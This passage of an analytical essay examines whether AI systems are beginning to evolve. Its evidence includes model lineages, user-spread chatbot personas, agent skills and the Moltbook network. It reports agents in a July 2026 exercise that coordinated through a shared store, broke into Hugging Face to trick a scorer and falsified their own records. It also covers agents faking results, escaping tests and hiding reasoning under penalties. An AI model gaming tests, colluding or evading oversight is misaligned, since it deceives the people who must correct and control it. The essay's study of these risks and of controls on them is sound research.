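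Laufer and colleagues traced the direction of change in several traits. The licence changed in 15 percent of the links between parent and child models, and 84 percent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from companies' restrictive licences to permissive ones, compared with about half if the changes were random. The listed task changed in 23 percent of links. Models that supported many languages tended to have offspring that listed only English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30 percent of derivative models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

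In the terms of the Price equation, these are changes in transmission, because each one compares a child with its parent. They don't measure selection, which would mean, for example, that models with permissive licences leave more descendants than others. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because fine-tuning software often writes their documentation. Licence labels are entered by people and provide no information about how a model behaves. The study is strong evidence that open-weight models multiply, form long lineages and vary quickly, but weak evidence about which behaviour succeeds.

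### Many breeders or an ecosystem

People choose each parent model on Hugging Face, modify it and publish the result. Boudry's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. By that test, the models' family trees show breeding by a very large number of people.

The licences best support the other reading, that an ecosystem is beginning to form. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms. Yet when a derivative's licence changed, it most often became Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. If developers can't ensure that a licence condition carries over to a model's descendants, they probably can't ensure that a safety feature does either.

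Decentralised breeding seems the better description for now, because the process would stop if people stopped uploading models. But no single breeder can remove a faulty line, because a developer who withdraws a model cannot control the models descended from it.

### Models that users want to keep

Users can influence how long a developer keeps a closed model running, even though they can't copy it. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought the older model back because users who were attached to it protested.

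The essay *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* describes the Keep4o campaign and says that some users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. It also claims that OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 over its safety team's objections, after testers had returned to it more often. If so, a measure of return visits had favoured flattery before the public saw that version. The essay argues a case and its author drafted it with AI assistance, so its account of decisions inside OpenAI needs better support. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, selecting against an unwanted trait as a breeder would.

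When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it only kept one model available for longer. User attachment would shape a lineage only if OpenAI built later models from GPT-4o or trained them to have whatever its users missed. That could easily happen, since companies want people to like their products, but GPT-4o's return is not evidence that it did.

### Personas that users pass on

Prompts can spread further than closed models because anyone can copy them. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described chatbots that adopted mystical personas and persuaded users to do things that created more such personas. She calls them "Spiral Personas", after a recurring theme in their messages. Most cases seemed parasitic to her, though she considered many fairly harmless, and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, people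 can get nearly any chatbot to produce such a persona, but Lopez found that only GPT-4o did so spontaneously.

Users spread the personas through short texts. A "seed" is a prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. A "spore" carries a particular persona to a new conversation or to another company's model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that users and personas often signed posts jointly, and that about 30 percent of cases developed into a project, such as spreading seeds. Users also pasted their chatbot's replies into other people's threads so that two chatbots could exchange messages, which one Reddit user described as "being used as copy and paste bots."

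Seeds could meet all four Darwinian conditions. Users copy them, the wording carries over, and both users and chatbots revise it. Versions that persuade more readers to repost them leave more copies. Users repost for their own reasons, such as comfort or a sense of taking part in something important, so seeds could become better at spreading without anyone intending it. That would be closer to selection without a breeder than anything on Hugging Face, even though people do the copying, as they do with chain letters.

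The evidence for this is thin, however. Lopez's cases come largely from what people chose to post, which leaves out personas that went no further. Similar texts may also have no common ancestor, since models trained on much the same writing may produce the same imagery in response to similar questions. *Persona Parasitology* notes that talk of parasites has mostly been descriptive, and considers what the comparison predicts. One prediction is that later seeds should be reposted more than early ones when researchers show both to similar readers. A positive result would be much better evidence of selection than a collection of striking posts.

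### Skill files

People also publicly share skills for agents. A skill is usually a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, report that there are more than two million public skills. They analysed 137,470 of them with a program that compares the descriptions, instructions and code of each pair of skills.

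Two thirds of the skills had at least one close relative, and 95 percent of the related pairs had different authors. Exact duplicates made up only 15 percent of the skills. Among skills with the same name, 97 percent of pairs differed in some way, so people mostly modify what they copy, or write similar skills independently. Zhu and colleagues warn that similarity doesn't prove descent. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but when the researchers left out the ten largest accounts, more than half of the remaining skills still had relatives.

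Agents do part of the selection among skills. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) explains that an agent first reads only the metadata of each available skill, and loads the full instructions if the description fits the task. A skill's description can therefore increase its use, whatever the quality of the rest of the skill. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label changes in the histories of frequently edited skills, and it labelled about 9 percent of them as meant to make a skill easier for agents to find. One developer added keywords about visualisation to a design skill so that agents would call it for more requests. More use doesn't by itself produce more copies, because a person or an agent still has to publish them.

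*After the Party* (2026) studied the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in the first half of 2026. No simple feature, such as a skill's size or number of downloads, reliably predicted whether it stayed listed after controlling for its age and the period in which it appeared. It is therefore unclear whether a skill's success depends on its traits, even though the top 10 percent of skills received 47 percent of all downloads, which looks like strong selection.

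Luck can produce very unequal downloads. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) points out that search rankings, stars and download counts can amplify adoption, so early success brings more success. If two identical skills start with one download each, and every new user picks one with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far, there is about an even chance that one will have at least three quarters of the total after 100 more downloads. An observer who saw only the result might look for a trait that made one skill win, even though the two are identical.

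Selection against worse versions also appears weak. In groups of at least three skills with the same name, Zhu and colleagues found that 67 percent of skills had a more complete alternative in the same group, yet all of them remained available. They measured completeness by length, code and coverage, so a more complete skill may not work better. Unlike an animal, which dies if it loses the competition for food, an obsolete skill can remain available because it costs almost nothing to store.

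Malicious skills provide a small test of whether a harmful trait spreads by itself. In January 2026, attackers placed more than 1,200 malicious skills in the OpenClaw ecosystem. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 22 skills ran the attackers' program, then examined their close relatives. The relatives usually had the same legitimate instructions without the malware, and only three links connected two skills that both contained malware. So the malware seems to have multiplied almost entirely because attackers published it, rather than because other people copied it.

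Deliberately breeding skills for safety doesn't look very effective either. Huang and colleagues examined 876 edits meant to make a skill more secure. One security scanner found fewer serious risks after 15 percent of the edits and more after 12.5 percent, while a second found fewer after 11 percent. Scanners are an uncertain guide, however. *After the Party* compared three and found that they disagreed on 38 percent of the skills they all covered. This disagreement also makes it hard for people to select against security faults.

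### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds about 185,000 that were active over eight months and together wrote more than 4 million posts. It also mentions continuing doubts about whether the accounts are really agents and how many people take part.

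*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that they posted more after a post had received many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted away from their declared personas. The site's voters were thus changing what agents wrote without planning to. However, these changes happen within each agent, and upvotes do not give a popular agent offspring. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the agents interact meaningfully or only act as if they did.

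### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and had to break into test software to retrieve a hidden code. Some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on these discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's computers, mainly to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

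OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran under reduced safeguards and that the main one involved was an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs and that its agents had also entered other organisations' systems.

Whether this resembled evolution depends on what is considered to be evolving, so the table separates the agents, the techniques they shared, and the models behind them.

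| Candidate | Copying | Inheritance | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | OpenAI launched them in batches | Only through messages that earlier agents had left | Different models, exercises and experiences | No sign that successful agents led to more agents |
| Techniques | Agents read and reused one another's methods | Yes, in messages and shared tools | Agents improved on earlier versions | Agents adopted what seemed to work |
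| Models | OpenAI trains new versions | Yes, through the weights | Yes, through training | Unknown; training may have rewarded cheating |

The agents' techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions fit the conditions for evolution best. Agents developed a series of increasingly sophisticated techniques and posted them for others, and about 7 percent of the agents whose records METR examined eventually used them. The message board also preserved knowledge beyond the life of any one agent. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same exercise as the board's founder received the founder's file of research and became its designated successor. An agent's messages stayed on the board even if a technical reset wiped its recent memory.

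This is closer to how a profession builds up know-how than to how bacteria adapt. Agents judged methods by reasoning about them and testing them, and useful methods spread within hours without any agent having offspring. The result is still relevant to evolvable AI because it adds a channel of inheritance that developers neither intended nor controlled. If agents launched next month could read this month's board, techniques could continue to be passed on even after the model changed.

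Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect parasites and cheats in an ecosystem to exploit their neighbours, but many of these agents helped each other at their own expense, even though they cheated the test. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise, to gain information for the group. METR attributes their participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers. Selection among the agents could not have produced that inclination in five days and without reproduction, so it must have come from the models' training or from the situation. The prediction of selfishness concerns many generations of competition, so the episode neither confirms nor refutes it. It does show that AI systems can cooperate to escape control without having evolved to do so.

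Selection may have played a role during training. If earlier agents had raised their scores by cheating or sharing answers, reinforcement learning would have made their successors more likely to do the same. This would be like a breeder using a test that favours an unwanted trait. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigators' remit, so this explanation remains a guess.

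They also had no remit to examine what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, or whether agents used the board against other targets. They couldn't run the main model, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This suggests the same behaviour would be harder in ordinary use, but it relies on OpenAI's own assessment.

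METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count measures misbehaviour rather than evolution, since an agent can misbehave without leaving descendants. METR has asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Researchers would need the same access to find out whether selection had favoured the behaviour.

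### What observation cannot show

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is missing. The Hugging Face trees contain only the links that developers logged, and a third of the models have no documentation. Zhu and colleagues could not obtain the contents of 21 percent of the skills in their listing. The developers of closed models rarely publish which model came from which. In July, some agents tampered with the records that investigators used to reconstruct events, so future records may be unreliable as well as incomplete. The "evolvability risk assessment" that Rana and Singh propose would help if it required operators to log the parent of every agent they start.

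The surviving examples are a biased sample. Huang and colleagues included only skills with more than three recorded changes, in projects with more than three stars, so they learned little about skills that people published and forgot. A trait can also seem to help skills survive when it doesn't. If people delete old skills more often, and old skills happen to have shorter descriptions, the remaining skills will have longer descriptions on average even though length didn't affect survival. *After the Party* therefore adjusted for age. Researchers can't make a similar correction for the personas or for GPT-4o, because nobody knows how many prompts failed to spread, and there are no user campaigns to study for models that people forgot.

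Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because almost any market loosely meets the conditions for evolution. Carmakers copy last year's model, change some features and drop the versions that don't sell. This can defensibly be called evolution, but it gives no reason to expect cars to escape their makers' control. The ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, but sales of many new products follow the same pattern. None of the cases here clearly shows a variant spreading because of a trait that nobody was selecting for. The seeds come closest, but only because so little is known about them.

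Müller and colleagues object to waiting for such evidence. They point out that before the COVID-19 pandemic, people knew how new animal viruses could reach humans and could have restricted those routes with stricter rules. Like their precautionary argument, this example supports acting early, regardless of how soon AI systems might evolve.

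## Forecasts and trends: how soon

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want regulation in place before evolvable AI exists, and Boudry supports part of their proposal. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, but neither has given a date or a probability. Any estimate has to come from related trends, such as how quickly AI agents are improving and how much AI research they already do.

### What each side says about timing

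Boudry quotes the April article's question of whether we were getting closer to "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". In the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller hoped that regulations would arrive before evolvable AI "would really take off". Boudry objected in a letter to PNAS. Müller and colleagues quote him as calling their view of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated".

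Boudry doubts that evolving AI will become a danger soon, mainly because people still breed AI as farmers breed animals. In his longer essay, though, he finds it plausible that some AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, either through an accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that time is short. The first is the pair of self-copying studies, in which the researchers supplied prepared or deliberately vulnerable machines. The second is how fast models are improving, for which they cite Anthropic's assessment of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. Such skills would help a system reach new machines, but they don't show that it could stay there or pass useful changes to its copies.

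They add that AI companies are secretive and that progress may speed itself up, so nobody should be confident about a timescale. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for "soon" as much as the case for "not yet". They also note that Hendrycks, who has experience in AI development, shares their intuition that regulators should act immediately. His agreement counts for less because the reply borrows one of its arguments from his paper, so the two are not independent. Boudry would like to hear more from psychologists and biologists about what it takes for a machine to have goals. That is a fair complaint about much of the debate, but two of the three people he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

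Boudry took the Wuhan line as a claim about timing and objected that the coronavirus had a long history of selection in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant the failure to restrict known routes of infection. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route. He notes that many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. Both sides have a point, because people can know that such markets are dangerous without knowing which virus will emerge from one. Regulators could likewise restrict agents' access to cloud accounts without predicting which agent would misuse it. But if the line is about failing to restrict known routes, it doesn't indicate how soon AI systems might evolve, even though "getting closer" sounds like a statement about time.

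### Whether precaution settles the question

The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international agreement on the environment and development, codified the precautionary principle. In the wording Müller and colleagues quote, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, with no condition about cost.

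Boudry objects that bans also harm people. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and that the AstraZeneca vaccine, which some countries suspended over blood clots, prevented more clots than it caused. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, still allows for a narrower rule against risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and Boudry takes seriously the idea that AI could pose such a risk.

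Disagreement about timing can matter more when a rule is expensive. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 should both support the rule, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. If the rule instead costs $500 billion a year, perhaps because it forbids any agent to start another, the chance has to exceed 1 in 20, and only the second person should support it.

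Precaution can therefore justify cheap measures even if we don't know how soon AI systems might evolve, which is probably why Boudry and his opponents agree on some of them. But if a policy makes sense even at a 1-in-1,000 risk, the case for it is not evidence that the risk is higher or that AI systems will evolve soon.

### Published forecasts of evolvable AI

No recent forecast appears to give a date for evolvable AI. The closest is from 1991, when the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin wrote that artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve were likely to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, or between about 2041 and 2091. They also expected control over this evolution to pass from people to the organisms, as Lo and Zhao (2026) recall in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

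Walter Bodmer recalls in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, once tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans, though they gave no date. Bodmer rejects the idea unless computers learn to replicate without human help. The idea is much older than the technology that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe, so its age does not support it, and the fact that it has not come true yet is only a weak reason to doubt it.

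The latest theoretical work is no more specific about timing. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, calls control of AI populations a "foreseeable engineering requirement" but says it remains uncertain when AI will evolve autonomously. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, write that people still have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated. They warn that the chance to shape AI evolution may be temporary but do not say how long it will last.

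### From generations to years

Boudry gives rough and varying figures for how much evolution he thinks the danger requires. One of his essays says that a desire for dominance would have to arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection", unless somebody programmed it. Another refers to millions of rounds of selection and reproduction. How many years this would take depends on the length of a generation.

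| Time per generation | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 4 hours | 5.5 months | 456 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 20 days | 55 years | 55,000 years |

A generation could plausibly take a minute for a prompt or a short program. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a new agent about every four hours, and the self-funding AI in the earlier example had a hypothetical copying time of 20 days. So "thousands of generations" could be reassuring when the system is a large model that has to earn its own computing power, but not when it is a set of prompts that agents rewrite and share all day.

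The number of generations isn't fixed either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three ways in which a population can adjust after its environment changes. In each generation the environment favours one of two actions, and only individuals that chose the favoured action leave offspring. If action A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A, so that some always survive. A lineage in which a fraction f choose A loses this much growth per generation, measured in logarithms:

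loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, so the lineage grows about 18 percent less per generation than the best one. If the best lineage starts as one individual in a thousand, it typically needs about 36 generations to make up half the population, or about 72 if it starts as one in a million. If no individual has the best behaviour, selection alone can't produce it.

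In ordinary Darwinian evolution, a population has to wait for a rare lineage to spread. Lo and Zhao show that it no longer has to wait when individuals can also learn and pass on what they learned. It adapts faster still when each agent generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed rises roughly with 2 ln n, where n is the number of variants. Ten variants give a gain of about 4.6 and a hundred about 9.2, so ten times as much testing only doubles the gain. If an agent has to test its variants one after another, the testing will also take longer in real time.

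This supports the claim that AI could evolve in fewer generations than living things if it learns effectively. But the speeds are per generation, and the model includes only two possible actions. More importantly, an agent in the model that judges its variants by the wrong standard reaches the wrong behaviour sooner with more testing, while its measured performance keeps improving.

### Trends in what agents can do

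The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR evaluated in March 2026. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Several estimates from 2026, including those of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the doubling time closer to four months.

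If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or a working month, in about 13 months. If it doubled every seven months, that would take about 23 months. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026, it also corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a quarter.

A long horizon makes it more plausible that an agent could finish the many steps needed to copy itself onto an unfamiliar machine, but it doesn't measure whether the agent could pass an identity check, pay its bills or go unnoticed. The separate tests of replication skills that the AI Security Institute tracks are more relevant. In those tests, agents did worse on the later steps than on the early ones, and neither the tests nor the horizon measures heredity.

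AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though people supervised the work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI's own target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

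In evolutionary terms, these figures describe who produces the variation. If Claude designs a better training method and Anthropic's managers decide to use it in the next model, an AI has produced the variation and people have done the selecting and copying. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast something closer to evolution. He gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. That would be one generation of reproduction with variation. For evolution, the successor would have to repeat the process in competition with other variants, and people could still decide which ones to run.

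Some evidence suggests that AI is not speeding up AI research enough for progress to run away. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reported no sustained doubling of research speed, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. A loop sustains itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. If a 10 percent improvement led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement would level off at about 21 percent. This matters to Boudry's case because he thinks escaped AI would threaten human existence only if it could improve itself too quickly for defenders to respond. The evidence so far supports his case, but a sharp rise in AI's share of research within six months is a reason to keep checking.

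Expert panels expect artificial general intelligence to arrive much later than the AI laboratories do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of predictions) predicted 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks its median expert underestimates progress.

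These panels are a poor guide to evolvable AI. AI might start to evolve long before it could do every office job, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue. General AI could also arrive quickly without evolution, since a company could build such a system and never let it copy itself.

### A chain of probabilities

One way to combine this evidence is to break the forecast into steps. AI systems would have to pass their own modifications on to successors (M), copy themselves without help (R) and survive outside human control (S). The probability of all three is

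P(M) × P(R given M) × P(S given M and R)

Suppose the chance of M by some fixed date is 0.8, the chance of R given M is 0.5, and the chance of S given both is 0.3. The chance of all three by that date is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 percent. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, because the same skills help with all of them. For example, an agent that can improve its own code is also more likely to get a copy running on an unfamiliar machine. Suppose the chance of R is 0.1 without M, and the chance of S is 0.02 unless both M and R happen. The overall chance of R is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the overall chance of S is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132. A forecaster who multiplied the overall chances would get 0.8 × 0.42 × 0.132, or about 4 percent, little more than a third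 of the correct 12 percent.

The steps also have to happen in the same lineage. The chain covers only one route to an ecosystem scenario. People could carry out some of the steps themselves, for example by hosting copies because they like them, so the total chance of such a scenario is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities.

The evidence is very uneven across the steps. Laboratories have demonstrated M, with people or fixed programs doing the copying, and have partly demonstrated R, on prepared machines. There is almost no evidence on S, so forecasters have the most room to disagree about it. If the chance of S were 0.1, the product would fall to 4 percent, and if it were 0.6, it would rise to 24 percent. Boudry and Müller could therefore agree about M and R and still make very different forecasts.

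Once all three steps are in place, selection should follow almost automatically. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that hide better, earn more or resist interference will replace the rest. But this replacement takes generations, so the 12 percent would be the chance that such evolution could start by the chosen date. Its harmful results might come much later.

### What could delay or hasten it

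In 2026, for the first time, leading companies interrupted their own work because of how their agents behaved. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. It later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

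Short pauses have little direct effect on the trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8 percent lower than it would have been. Pauses matter more if companies use the time to build safeguards that make self-copying harder. Pauses don't affect the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Open weights could hasten evolvable AI simply because more people can try. If 10,000 people run capable agents at home, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting one copy itself freely, the chance that at least one person does so within a year is about 63 percent. With 100 people, it would be about 1 percent. This calculation doesn't estimate whether the copies would last.

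Competition increases the number of agents in another way. Cadotte notes that organisations gain from deploying more agents as long as each one is worth more than it costs. Cheaper computing therefore leads to larger populations, even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

The design of AI products may delay the evolution of AI systems. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop. Nothing in such a product lasts long enough to have descendants. Agents with permanent memory are a trend in the opposite direction, since their notes can outlast the models that wrote them.

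### The proposed controls

The abstract of the April article, in The Living Library, proposes to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

If replication were gated, no AI system could start a copy without human approval. Boudry also wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. Requiring approval would slow evolution, because a lineage that waits a day for each permission needs almost three years to get through 1,000 generations. But gating is less useful than it may seem if some copies escape approval. Cadotte shows that unauthorised copies can keep increasing even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. For example, if each unauthorised copy leaves an average of 0.7 successors and ten new ones escape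 per generation, their number settles at about 33. If the authorised population then doubles and the same proportion of its copies escape, that number eventually doubles too.

Repeated escapes also give evolution repeated chances, as happens when an animal virus that spreads poorly among people keeps infecting them. If each copy leaves an average of 0.7 successors, an escaped copy and its descendants total about 3.3 copies on average before they die out. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change that would let its line grow, 100 escapes give about a 28 percent chance of such a change, and 1,000 escapes give about 96 percent. A line with that change could still die out by chance. A defender who has seen every escaped line die out so far might wrongly conclude that the problem is under control.

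Alternating between rules can also backfire. Suppose one rule lets each agent in pool A start two successors in pool B and lets agents in pool B start none, while another rule does the reverse. A population that starts in pool A dies out under either rule alone, but it doubles every generation if the rules alternate, beginning with the first. Real rules would rarely fit together so neatly, but the example shows why regulators have to test sequences of rules as well as single ones.

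Treating variants as genetic material would require records of descent. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models (which score a model's answers in training) and deployment settings. If a fault appeared in one agent, investigators could then find related agents. Records slow evolution only if someone acts on them, and people who want to hide a lineage won't keep any.

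Selection against deception is the most delicate of the three. Lo and Zhao find that penalties must be strong enough to deter self-serving behaviour but not so strong that evasion becomes the better strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that a self-serving agent gets 10 units to reproduce with and is caught 60 percent of the time. A helpful agent gets 8, and inspectors wrongly penalise it 10 percent of the time. An evasive agent gets 10, uses 3 to hide and is never caught. On average, the helpful agent keeps the most only if the penalty is between 4 and 10 units, because a smaller penalty favours the self-serving agent and a larger one favours the evasive agent.

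| Penalty | Self-serving | Helpful | Evasive | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7 | Self-serving |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7 | Helpful |
| 12 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 7 | Evasive |

The harshest penalty fails because it also punishes helpful agents that inspectors misjudge. More accurate inspection would widen the range of penalties that work. Lo and Zhao cite a real case in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

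They also warn that good behaviour established under control may fade after the restrictions end, but say it could last if people restore only the systems that have helped them after a failure. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once, and being helpful then acts as insurance for a lineage. In the model where people provide only this restoration, the insurance fails if they judge too inaccurately who helped, or if the systems become too good at restoring themselves. It also depends on people making the effort to judge, which they may leave to others because everybody benefits from helpful AI whether or not they take part.

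### Markers to watch

The five properties in Rana and Singh's checklist can serve as early signs of evolving AI. The markers and evidence summary in the table come from applying these properties to the experiments and observations described earlier.

| Property | What an observer would look for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new instances | An agent installs a working copy that nobody approved | Laboratory copies on prepared or vulnerable machines |
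| Heritable persistence | New instances begin with changes that their parent made | Yes, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a fixed program doing the copying |
| Variation | Agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code | Common in research systems |
| Selection | Some variants leave more descendants because of a trait nobody chose | No clear case |
| Access to resources | Agents control browsers, cloud accounts or robots | Common, with access granted by people |

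Rana and Singh would release a system only if it meets explicit limits. An agent may not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, and an independent log must record its riskier actions. Every variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. The agent must also pass shutdown tests that its developer specified in advance, under conditions that differ from its training. Rana and Singh call these limits thresholds, but most are prohibitions, which makes a breach easy to recognise. They give no figures for the harder judgements, such as how much inherited memory is too much.

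Tests of single agents can also go out of date without any agent changing. In an example based on Cadotte's argument, 90 percent of a population makes unauthorised copies in 1 percent of its attempts to reproduce, and the remaining 10 percent, a riskier variant, does so in 5 percent. The average is 1.4 percent, below the permitted 2 percent. If the riskier variant leaves 10 percent more descendants per generation, it makes up a quarter of the population after about 12 generations, and the average passes the limit. At four hours per generation, this takes about two days, and an inspector would have to measure the population again to notice.
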